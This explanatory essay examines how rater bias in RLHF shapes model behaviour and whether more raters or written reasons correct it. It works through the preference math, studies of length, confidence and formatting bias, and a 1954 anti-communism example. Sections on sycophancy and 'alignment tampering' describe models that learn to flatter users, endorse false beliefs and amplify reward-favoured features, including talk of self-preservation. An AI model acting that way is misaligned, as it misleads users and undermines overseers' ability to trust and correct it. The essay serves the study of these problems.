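# Rater bias in AI trained on human feedback, and whether more raters or stated reasons correct it

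## How raters' judgments become a model's behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's opinions of its outputs. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether an explanation is clear or a joke is in poor taste. Human raters compare outputs and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. The developer then trains the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the standard procedure to 2017 and lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat among the models trained with it.

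Raters' mental shortcuts, politics and culture influence their choices, and any consistent bias in those choices will also bias the training. A developer can try to correct this by asking several raters about the same outputs and combining their answers (aggregation), or by asking raters to give reasons for their choices (justification). Which biases either remedy can detect or remove depends on how a rating affects the model's behaviour, so it helps to follow a single rating through the training process.

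### From a choice to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reproduces an answer from InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, to the question of what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. The answer opened with a claim that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, then discussed the size of the cannonball and the material of the pumpkin, and mentioned only at the end that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this habit of hedging came partly from the ratings. They had told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning candour about what one does not know, and the raters may have ended up rewarding hedges.

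Suppose a rater chose the hedging answer, A, over a blunt one, B, which says simply that the pumpkin explodes. This comparison is invented, as Ouyang and colleagues did not trace the model's hedging to particular ratings. The prompt, the two outputs and the rater's choice make up a preference pair.

To learn anything from the pair, the developer needs an assumption about where choices come from. The usual one is that every output has a hidden quality score, r, and that a rater picks the higher-scoring output more often as the gap between the scores widens:

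P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Here β is the assumed reliability of the rater. At β = 0, the choice is a coin toss regardless of the scores. As β grows without limit, the chance that the rater picks the higher-scoring output approaches 100%. At β = 1, the rater picks A about 73% of the time if its score is higher by 1, and about 88% if it is higher by 2. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a formal argument for this curve: if all we know about a person is how far, on average, their choices fall short of the best available, this distribution adds no further assumption.

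Developers typically fix β rather than estimate it. The common version of the formula, the Bradley-Terry model, implicitly sets it to 1, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Raters' choices alone can't determine β, because the formula uses only the product of β and the score gap. A careless rater comparing very different outputs can therefore produce the same pattern of choices as a careful rater comparing similar ones. To estimate β, developers need some outputs whose quality they already know.

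The reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that produces a single number. The developer adjusts the model so that the formula gives high probability to the choices raters made, by minimising −log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output), averaged over all pairs. For the pumpkin pair, each adjustment raises the score of A and lowers the score of B, with the strongest effect when the current scores rank the two the wrong way round. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine outputs at a time, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, over about 33,000 prompts.

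A lot of information is lost at this step. Some interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer an output, but developers generally reduce the answer to a win or loss before training, as Nathan Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF. The reasons behind a disagreement are lost too. If 73 out of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting gap is ln(73/27), or about 1, whether all 100 lean mildly towards A and sometimes choose B by mistake, or 73 firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B.

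### From a score to behaviour

In the last stage the developer trains the main model to maximise

average reward − λ × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities of outputs have moved from the old ones. The penalty is there because the reward model is only accurate on text resembling what it was fitted to. Without it, as Casper and colleagues note, models often learn to produce nonsense that happens to score well.

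This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out following earlier work:

new probability of an output = old probability × exp(r/λ) / Z

Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Rafailov and colleagues write β where this section has λ. It has nothing to do with the reliability of raters.)

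Rater bias affects the model's odds of producing output A rather than output B. Z cancels in the ratio, so the new odds are the old odds multiplied by exp((r_A − r_B)/λ). When β is 1 and the scores fit perfectly, r_A − r_B is the logarithm of the raters' odds of preferring A to B, so the multiplier is those odds raised to the power 1/λ.

Suppose raters prefer the hedging answer 60-40, which is odds of 1.5, and the starting model produces A and B equally often. With λ = 1, the trained model gives the hedging answer 60% of the time, matching the raters. With λ = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the model gives the hedging answer 98% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.02, which in theory multiplies the odds by several hundred million. That figure shouldn't be read as a measured effect, because real training runs stop well short of the optimum,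 reward models never fit each pair exactly, and the main InstructGPT models had an extra term in the objective that tied them to ordinary text. But the calculation does show that when λ is small, training can make a model almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of raters preferred.

The habit can also spread to subjects that no rater looked at. InstructGPT's final training stage used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, only the reward model's scores. If the reward model has learned to treat hedging as a mark of quality, it will reward hedging there too. Rafailov and colleagues' method does without a separate reward model and adjusts the main model directly on the preference pairs. But it optimises the same objective under the same choice model, so a bias in the pairs can affect the model's behaviour in the same way.

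### What the method assumes about raters

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions in this procedure: that each rater has a preference about the output, that the rating task captures it, and that combining raters who disagree recovers the true signal. They accept that all three are reasonable when one output is plainly better than the other, because raters then understand the question in the same way and hold steady views on it, and most disagreement is random.

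The assumptions seem less secure for judgments about values. Some raters contradict their own earlier ratings, which makes it doubtful that they had a preference to record. The task can also fail to capture a preference that does exist. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each rater can be consistent and still disagree with the others, because they are answering different questions. In the 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert makes a related complaint that the reward model has to compress honesty, tone, format and length into a single score, along with the rater's culture and the interface the rater used.

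As for disagreement, the method models it as noise around one true score. When preferences differ, Casper and colleagues observe, the majority wins.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that a noisy-choice model with a learned β can approximate many known systematic biases well enough to improve the inferred rewards, although overestimating β is especially harmful. But no positive β reverses the direction of a preference, so if most raters pick the worse output, that output still gets the higher score.

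Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, gave each comparison its own β. A language model estimated how likely it was that the rater's choice reflected a cognitive bias, and β fell from near 1 towards 0 as that likelihood rose, so that suspect comparisons counted for less. They built training data in which the biased answer was preferred to the correct one three times out of four. Models trained with the variable β picked the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it. This is encouraging for errors like the gambler's fallacy, where there is a known correct answer, and they used a small set of labelled examples to calibrate the detector for each type of bias. They left out stereotyping, which they class as a social bias. It is much less clear what the detector would be calibrated against when two raters differ over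 politics.

### Random error, group bias and shared bias

The choice model has one place to put every departure from the true score. For judging remedies it is better to have three.

Random error differs from rater to rater. For example, someone near the end of a shift might mix up the two columns and click on the wrong answer. If each rater is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 84% of the time and a majority of nine is right 95% of the time. Fitting the reward model already does some of this averaging, since misclicks on thousands of separate pairs don't consistently favour one kind of answer.

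Group bias is a bias in ratings that is common to one social or political group of raters and absent from others. Suppose raters from two rival parties compare two answers about gun control, and each side picks the answer closer to its own position. Hiring more raters from the same pool makes the overall result reflect the pool's make-up more precisely, but it doesn't remove the bias. A developer who has several ratings per pair and knows who gave them can see the disagreement.

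Shared bias pushes the judgments of nearly all available raters in the same direction. The preference for answer A, the hedging answer about the pumpkin, may be an example. Every rater had instructions to reward humility, so a second or a tenth rater might well have chosen A too, and their agreement would have looked like evidence that A was better. Casper and colleagues likewise warn that raters' mistakes can be correlated, for example when the constraints they have to apply lead them to favour evasive answers. Counting votes cannot reveal an error like this. A written reason might, if a rater wrote that A was better because it admitted uncertainty and a researcher then noticed that there was hardly any uncertainty to admit.

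### The raters behind InstructGPT

InstructGPT is also one of the few cases where something is known about who the raters were. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues describe them as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey:

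| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Nationality | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17%; Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean 5% each |
| Highest education | undergraduate degree 52.6%, master's degree 36.8%, high school 10.5%, doctorate 0% |

With so few respondents, 22% is about four people. Later accounts make the numbers sound more certain than they are. Casper and colleagues report that roughly 50% of the raters were Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals, without mentioning that more than half the pool did not respond. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of developers' published documents, places 53% of the raters in Southeast Asia, but that figure comes from a question about ethnicity in the raters' survey.

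OpenAI's researchers screened the contractors, checking among other things whether they flagged sensitive text and ranked outputs as the researchers did, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. Casper and colleagues see a clear selection effect in this, and they seem right, since people who judged as OpenAI's researchers did were more likely to be hired. But Ouyang and colleagues recruited a separate set of raters who took no screening test and produced no training data. These raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened raters, and they preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 at about the same rate. So the model had not merely learned the quirks of the people who trained it. However, the new raters came from the same two vendors, so they are a weak test for any bias common to that workforce.

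Because of cost, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each. This made it impossible to observe disagreement on those pairs, whether from a mistake or a real difference of opinion among raters.

### Human and AI ratings in 2026

Leading developers have since published less about their raters. *Decoding Alignment* found no further information from OpenAI for GPT-4 and later work. AI feedback, in which a model rather than a person compares the outputs, has replaced some of the human raters' work. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known.

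People are still involved. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) says the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but does not give their number or backgrounds. The card also describes the later stages of training as aimed at the values in a written constitution, so raters' tastes are not the only target. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data, reports from users who press the feedback buttons, and synthetic data from other models, but does not separate human ratings from AI ratings.

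Cost explains some of the shift. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at around $500,000, with delivery over about six weeks. He says many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. Doing so probably doesn't remove human bias. Horter and colleagues cite several studies in which language models pick up people's cognitive biases from pretraining text or later fine-tuning, and a model with those biases may carry them into its own ratings.

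According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected it. Developers also normally keep their instructions to raters private, so outsiders can do little to audit how those instructions affect the ratings and, in turn, the model's behaviour.

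## Rater preferences for length, confidence and flattery, and how training enlarges them

The pumpkin answer hedged too much, perhaps because OpenAI had told its raters to reward humility. Raters without such an instruction seem to prefer confident answers, and a confident tone also makes them worse at noticing mistakes.

### Confident answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowd workers to score outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked the same outputs for ten types of error, including refusing a reasonable request, making factual mistakes and misrepresenting the request. Refusals lowered the overall score most, while factual mistakes and misrepresentations lowered it much less.

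Raters may not mind factual mistakes very much, or they may not see them. A second experiment bears on this. Hosking and colleagues put a hidden instruction in front of each request, telling the model to answer in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", or else "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". (Two further instructions made the language simpler or more complex.) Crowd workers then marked factual errors, with directions to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. Since the tone instruction might change how many mistakes the model made, the three researchers also checked a subset of 300 outputs themselves. These are the shares of outputs marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals:

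| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers' rate was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious outputs, but less than a tenth of it for assertive ones. The pattern was the same for misrepresentations of the request.

The researchers' figures are rough. There were 300 outputs across five conditions, or about 60 each, so 24.6% is around 14 outputs. The researchers also knew what they were testing and concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. But neither problem seems big enough to explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

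Using several raters did not prevent this. In the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues collected four judgments per output and took the most common answer on each error. The second experiment used a similar set-up. The crowd workers seem to have missed the same errors, as one would expect if they shared a bias.

Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall scores (0.68), although better answers may simply sound more assertive. Longer answers scored higher too, until they became repetitive. The paper has only preliminary evidence about what training does with these preferences. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same quality score, but the models differed in many other ways.

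### How 55% can become 98%

Training can enlarge a preference for length in the same way as the 60-40 preference for hedging, even if the majority is smaller. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, so the reward model learns a length bonus of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With a penalty weight λ of 0.05, training multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(0.20/0.05), or about 55. If half the model's answers were long before training, about 98% are long afterward.

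In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive an equivalent formula and put typical values of λ between 0.01 and 0.1. With λ at 0.1, the model in the example gives long answers 88% of the time. With λ at 0.01, it would in theory give a short answer only once in 500 million times.

The result also depends on the starting model. If only 10% of its answers are long, training with λ = 0.05 raises the share to 86%. A very lopsided start can even outweigh the raters' preference. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse". Training with λ = 1 reproduces the raters' split if the model starts out balanced. But if 99% of the model's answers are long at the start, 98.5% are still long after training on raters who prefer short ones 60-40.

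A length bonus of 0.20 affects which of two fixed answers scores higher only when they are nearly equal in quality. If raters would choose the shorter answer 70% of the time on quality alone, its advantage is about 0.85, much larger than the bonus. But a model in training can produce a longer version of the better answer and be rewarded for both quality and length, so answers can get longer everywhere even if no rater ever put length before substance.

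Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty in two, so that developers can control the variety of outputs separately from closeness to the starting model. At one setting, a 55% preference for long answers produces 55% long answers, if the starting model gives long and short answers equally often. This stops the enlargement but leaves the original bias in place. But enlarging the majority's choice is useful when the minority ratings are mistakes. If 55% of raters pick the correct answer and the rest misclick, a developer would want the model to give the correct answer nearly always. The same mathematics filters out random error and enlarges bias, and developers can't tell from the ratings alone which it is doing.

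### Agreement with the user

With flattery, the answer raters favour depends on who is asking. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study prompts in which the user holds a false belief. They compare sycophantic answers, which endorse the belief, with answers that correct it, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the sycophantic answer over all such pairs. If their model of how raters choose fits the raters, light training makes the AI more sycophantic when this average is positive and less sycophantic when it is negative.

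The effect of training on sycophancy depends on how strongly raters prefer one answer over the other, as well as on how many pairs they lean towards agreement. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the endorsing answer on nine pairs out of ten, which contributes log-odds of +0.20 per pair. On the tenth, the endorsing answer is so bad that only 5% prefer it, which contributes −2.94. The average is about −0.11, so light training would reduce sycophancy even though raters lean towards agreement on most pairs. Heavier training depends more on the highest-scoring answers, so a few flattering answers with very high scores can make it increase sycophancy instead.

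To test how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt and scored them with public reward models. Endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30-40% of prompts. The researchers then used best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsing answers had the advantage and fell on the others. Overall, a model fully trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the version before that training.

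When raters prefer an answer that endorses a mistake, it may be because the answer feels more supportive or because they share the misconception. If shared misconceptions explain much of the preference, people who rate answers to their own prompts should produce more sycophantic models than people who rate answers to strangers' prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it. If true, it would be a reason for caution about ratings that users give through feedback buttons.

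They also derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward for answers that endorse false beliefs. The penalty is just large enough to keep sycophancy at the starting model's level, and they prove that no other way of keeping it there changes the trained model less. They have not tried the correction in training, and using it requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs.

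### Biases that people reject in a direct comparison

Some reward models favour features that people, when asked directly, mildly dislike. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while changing as little else as possible. The plainer answer in each pair was also a rewrite, so that traces of rewriting would not give the exaggerated one away. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice was taken as the human preference. Four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges compared the same kinds of pairs.

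The reward models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. On jargon and vagueness, they conflicted more often than the roughly 50% expected by chance. Across the five features, the correlation between an answer having a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

People liked lists, and the reward models mostly agreed with them. People chose the flattering answer about half the time and the reward models chose it at a similar rate, but the commercial judges chose it roughly 75-85% of the time.

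A likely source of the mismatch is other differences between the answers in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training examples, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters preferred it 54.4% of the time. Perhaps those answers tended to be more expert, and raters chose them for their expertise. A preference pair doesn't record the reason, so the reward model can learn to reward the jargon itself. A 54.4% preference corresponds to a bonus of about 0.18, almost as large as the bonus for length in the example above. With λ = 0.05, a model that used jargon in half its answers would end up using it in 97% of them.

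So a reward model's bias toward a feature doesn't prove that its raters considered the feature and liked it. Their choices still caused the bias, but only because the feature happened to accompany something they wanted. The people in this experiment may have been unusually attentive, though, and a hurried rater might not object to jargon. In four of the five studies they had to write detailed justifications, and they saw each feature in exaggerated form.

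Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to repair the reward models with extra data. They took training pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to keep scoring the originally chosen answer higher. Conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Performance on a general benchmark barely changed.

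Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where conflict fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points, compared with only 3.4 points for length. Conflict rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had favoured lists and sycophancy no more than people did, so the extra training overcorrected. A developer would need to know how people judge a feature before deciding to correct a reward model's preference for it.

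Other biases are harder to connect to anything a rater could have wanted. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to search for features that a leading open reward model scored highly but that Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for a human judge, rejected. These included triple spaces between words in answers to questions about politics, and invented detail about events that never happened. Claude preferred the answers with invented detail only 15.6% of the time.

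### How little biased data it takes

People have some preferences about formatting. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, looked at about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. Lists appeared in 38.8% of the preferred answers and 31.7% of the others. GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. In a different set of comparisons, bold text appeared in 42.8% of the answers it preferred and 16.8% of those it rejected.

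They then tested how much biased data it takes to bias a reward model. They began with a dataset from which they had removed all samples containing lists or bold text, and added pairs in which the preferred answer had the formatting and the other did not. The test was how often the reward model chose a formatted answer over the same answer without formatting:

| Biased pairs added | Chooses lists | Chooses bold |
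|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% of the data | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is no more than about 500 pairs. The set-up helps explain these striking results. After the cleaning, nothing in the data counted against lists, so the added pairs were almost the only evidence about them. Real datasets can have nearly as little evidence about rare features. In one open collection of 700,000 pairs, only about 2% of answers contain bold text.

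Training a language model on the biased scores made lists and bold text more common in its answers. The increase was larger when the model kept generating new answers for the reward model to score than when it trained once on a fixed batch, even with the same number of prompts. This fits the earlier arithmetic, since adding formatting is an easier way to raise the score than improving the content.

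Removing the affected data works poorly. Training on the cleaned dataset still produced some preference for bold text, and when Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair containing lists or bold, they lost 57% of their data and got a worse reward model. Training a reward model to score formatting separately from quality worked better. The preference for bold fell from 89% to 50.5%, and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy.

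### An audit of five reward models

By 2026, several widely used reward models had the opposite bias, favouring shorter answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent open reward models and an older one on school mathematics problems. The older model favoured padded answers. Several of the recent ones, whose developers had curated the training data to counter length bias, penalised padding so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

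The bias towards confidence was more consistent. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy in choosing them fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models favoured the confident one over the hedged one. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers also trusted confident answers more, but Fein and colleagues didn't trace the reward models' bias to the models' raters.

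To test for sycophancy, the researchers took only questions that the reward model had got right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The rate at which models followed the suggestion ranged from 24% for the best of the five to 63% for the older model. One of the recent models, from the Allen Institute for AI, followed it 58% of the time.

Fein and colleagues also tried a simple fix. A reward model represents an answer as a long list of numbers. They found the direction in which those numbers shift when an answer becomes, for example, more hedged, and removed that component before the model computed its score. This reduced the biases about length and uncertainty, and also a tendency to favour options by their position in a list. At worst, average accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The fix did not work for sycophancy. Whatever reduced agreement with wrong suggestions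 also reduced agreement with correct ones, or caused some other loss.

Correcting one bias can create other problems. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter, but also more confidently worded and less accurate on open trivia questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. The same training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

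Developers generally check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on such a set can show whether a bias has gone or has moved to another feature, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. To find out, the developer has to optimise a model against the repaired reward and measure several features of its output at once. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repair methods and found this evidence reported for none of them.

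Measuring length, confidence and flattery requires deciding when each is a fault. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes an audit in which a language model checks answers for sycophancy, unsupported confidence and unnecessary length, and counts each one only if the user's request doesn't justify it. That seems better than measuring length alone, since some questions need a long answer.

### Biases attached to better answers

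A bias can also grow even when every rater chooses correctly. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show how this can happen when a model's good answers share an unwanted feature. The preference data come from the model's own outputs, so the model affects what it will learn. The researchers call this alignment tampering, though the model need not intend it.

One experiment used a language model trained so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", about half its answers were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were poor and did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. It did not favor the word itself, since it chose the answer without "AI" 79.4% of the time when two answers had similar content. But because the good answers were the ones that mentioned "AI", only the preferred answer mentioned it in 41.21% of the resulting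 pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. A survey with human raters gave similar figures, 36.05% and 1.31%.

The reward model fitted to GPT-4.1's rankings learned to favour the word "AI", scoring the answer that contained it higher in 76.9% of new pairs with otherwise similar content. Full training raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19.4% to 100%, and choosing the best of 16 answers raised it from 20% to 60%. Choosing the best of several answers also increased nine more worrying biases, including sexist claims, promotion of Coca-Cola and talk of self-preservation.

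These results come from a model built to have the problem, and Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether the problem arises in ordinary training. When they trained two ordinary models on the biased data, mentions of "AI" rose only from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. But even a weak link between bias and quality can increase the bias. When biased answers were only slightly better than the others, choosing the best of 16 still tripled the bias, from 11.0% to 33.2%. When there was no difference in quality, the bias did not grow.

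More raters would not help here, because they would confirm choices that were already right. Written reasons look more promising, since a rater could explain that an answer won on accuracy, and a developer could try to keep the reward model from giving credit for the word "AI". But Hahm and colleagues also tried four outside reward models that scored answers *lower* for mentioning "AI" when the content was otherwise similar. Best-of-N still increased mentions of "AI", because these reward models correctly gave higher scores to the better answers, and those were the ones containing the word. To fix this, a developer would have to get the model to produce good answers without the bias, so that best-of-N could select them.

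Existing fixes mostly traded quality for less bias. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features held mentions of "AI" to 59% and 67% under full training, but the resulting models beat the starting model only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third design, the bias reached 100%, and the resulting model won more than 90% of the time. Collecting new rankings after each round of training suppressed the bias by the fifth round, but quality also improved more slowly.

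## Cold War anti-communism, a bias that nearly all raters share

In the alignment-tampering experiments, the raters chose the better answers, but training still increased the bias. A different problem arises when nearly all the raters share a bias. Attitudes from seventy years ago are easier to judge than present-day examples, which are hard to agree on because most people who might point out such a bias share it.

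In a hypothetical example, an American company in 1954 is training a language model and hires members of the public to rate its answers. The raters compare two answers to the question of whether a college should dismiss a mathematics lecturer who admits to being a Communist. Answer A gives the case for dismissal and the case for judging lecturers by their teaching. Answer B says the college should dismiss him at once and gives no argument. Most readers today would probably prefer A. There is good evidence of what raters in 1954 would have thought.

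### American opinion in 1954

In 1954, Samuel Stouffer, a sociologist at Harvard, ran a large survey of American attitudes to communism and civil liberties. *The Art of Opinion Research*, by the law professors Blum and Kalven (1956), reviews it at length. Between May and July, more than 500 interviewers put 85 questions to about 5,000 members of the public and 1,500 community leaders. According to the archive record of the data, Stouffer's *Communism, Conformity, and Civil Liberties Study, 1954* (1984), the leaders held 14 kinds of local position in cities of 10,000 to 150,000 people. They included mayors, union presidents and commanders of the American Legion, a veterans' organisation.

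In his 1955 book on the survey, Stouffer reported that 89% of the public would dismiss an admitted Communist from a college teaching post, and 68% would dismiss one from a job as a store clerk. Only 27% would let an admitted Communist make a speech in their community, compared with 51% of the leaders. A report from the time, The Harvard Crimson's *Civil Liberties Upheld More by Community*, also gives a ratio of about two to one.

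Education made an even bigger difference. On Stouffer's scale of tolerance for nonconformists, 66% of college graduates were in the most tolerant group, compared with 16% of those with only a grade-school education. The sociologist David Riesman called this the most salient difference in the data, even after separating it from age, income and region.

So the bias was more widely shared on some questions than on others. Almost any group of raters would have given the company the same answer about whether a Communist should be allowed to teach. But raters in a pool with plenty of graduates would have disagreed among themselves about whether a Communist should be allowed to make a speech, and a developer with several ratings per pair could have seen that disagreement.

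Some of the agreement may have been insincere. Lindsay Rogers, a critic of polling whom Blum and Kalven quote, thought people would pretend to be harsher on Communists than they were when talking to a stranger. Stouffer disagreed. His interviewers had noticed almost no unease, and hardly anyone seemed to have the Communist danger on their mind, as he would have expected if they were feigning vigilance. He wrote that Americans "do not lie awake nights worrying about either communists or civil liberties". Anonymous ratings would have removed part of the bias if Rogers was right. But if Stouffer was right, most raters would have been sincere and not very interested in the subject, and the company would have seen nothing worrying in their manner.

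Loose wording may have hidden some disagreement too. One question was whether an admitted Communist should go to jail. Blum and Kalven point out that a person could say yes because they wanted Congress to pass a new law, or because they thought the law already made membership a crime.

To guard against error, Stouffer had two national polling agencies separately survey more than 2,400 members of the public each. Their results were very close, which Blum and Kalven call a "stunning confirmation" that the sampling methods worked. But they add in a footnote that the agencies drew their samples in similar ways and could have made the same mistake. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a review of research on human feedback for text-generating models, similarly warns that raters may all agree and all be wrong.

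Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran a comparable check on InstructGPT's raters. They divided the raters into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four groups and tested it on the fifth. The model predicted the left-out raters' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters from the groups it was trained on. The small gap is reassuring, but the company in 1954 could have got the same result, because the fifth group would have disliked Communists as much as the other four.

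### Why 101 raters can do worse than one

Suppose answer A is 0.5 better than answer B on the choice formula's quality scale, but hostility to Communists lowers A's perceived quality by 0.8 for every rater. The raters then choose as if the quality gap were 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. With β = 1, each rater picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.3)), or 0.43, and so makes the wrong choice 57% of the time.

That is only slightly worse than tossing a coin. But if 101 raters each decide alone and the company goes with the majority, it gets the wrong answer about 93% of the time. For an odd number of raters n, the chance that the majority is right is

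Σ C(n,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over every k greater than n/2

where p is the chance that one rater is right and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. As n grows, the share of votes for A settles closer and closer to p. If p is 0.43, a large panel will almost never give A more than half its votes. A majority of 1,001 would get this pair right about once in a million times.

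The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result, now called Condorcet's jury theorem, in 1785. People usually cite its optimistic half. If every voter is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, then the majority is more reliable than a single voter and approaches certainty as the group grows. But if every voter is more likely to be wrong, a larger group makes a wrong majority more likely. In the lecturer example, the raters never confer, so independence holds for this pair, but they are more likely than not to be wrong.

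This would be hard to notice from average results. On some prompts the better answer is also the more anti-communist one, for instance when the worse answer repeats a false claim from a Soviet newspaper. The bias then helps. If the better answer again leads by 0.5, the raters act on a gap of 1.3 and each is right 79% of the time. Here is how often the majority is right if half the prompts are of each kind:

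| Raters | Bias against the better answer | Bias in its favour | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 79% | 61% |
| 3 | 39% | 88% | 64% |
| 9 | 32% | 97% | 65% |
| 101 | 7% | over 99% | 53% |

A single rater is right 61% of the time overall, but a majority vote of 101 raters is right only 53% of the time. With an accuracy of 0.61 per rater, Condorcet's formula predicts more than 98%. The formula fails because, across the whole set of prompts, the raters' errors are correlated. If one rater gets a prompt wrong, the bias probably misleads the others on that prompt too.

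Small panels make the problem harder to spot. Going from one rater to nine raises overall accuracy by about four points, but all the improvement comes from prompts on which the bias helps. A developer looking only at overall accuracy could reasonably take the increase as a sign that adding raters works.

RLHF normally fits scores to all the choices instead of taking a vote on each pair, but that doesn't correct the bias here. The best-fitting score gap between A and B is −0.3, however many people rate them. With 100 ratings, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.2, so the developer might still suspect that the two answers were equally good. With 10,000 ratings, the standard error is 0.02, so the estimate is very precise but still wrong. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, training with a penalty weight λ of 0.1 cuts A to about 5% of answers.

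A bias of this size reverses only fairly close comparisons. If A were better by 2 instead of 0.5, 77% of raters would choose it despite their hostility to Communists.

### Two questions about reporters

More ratings of the same pair can't expose a shared bias, but a different question sometimes can. In 1948 the survey researchers Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters from abroad come in and send home the news as they saw it. They also asked whether a Communist country like Russia should let American reporters do the same. Among people who got the question about Communist reporters first, 36% said yes to it, compared with 73% of those who got it second.

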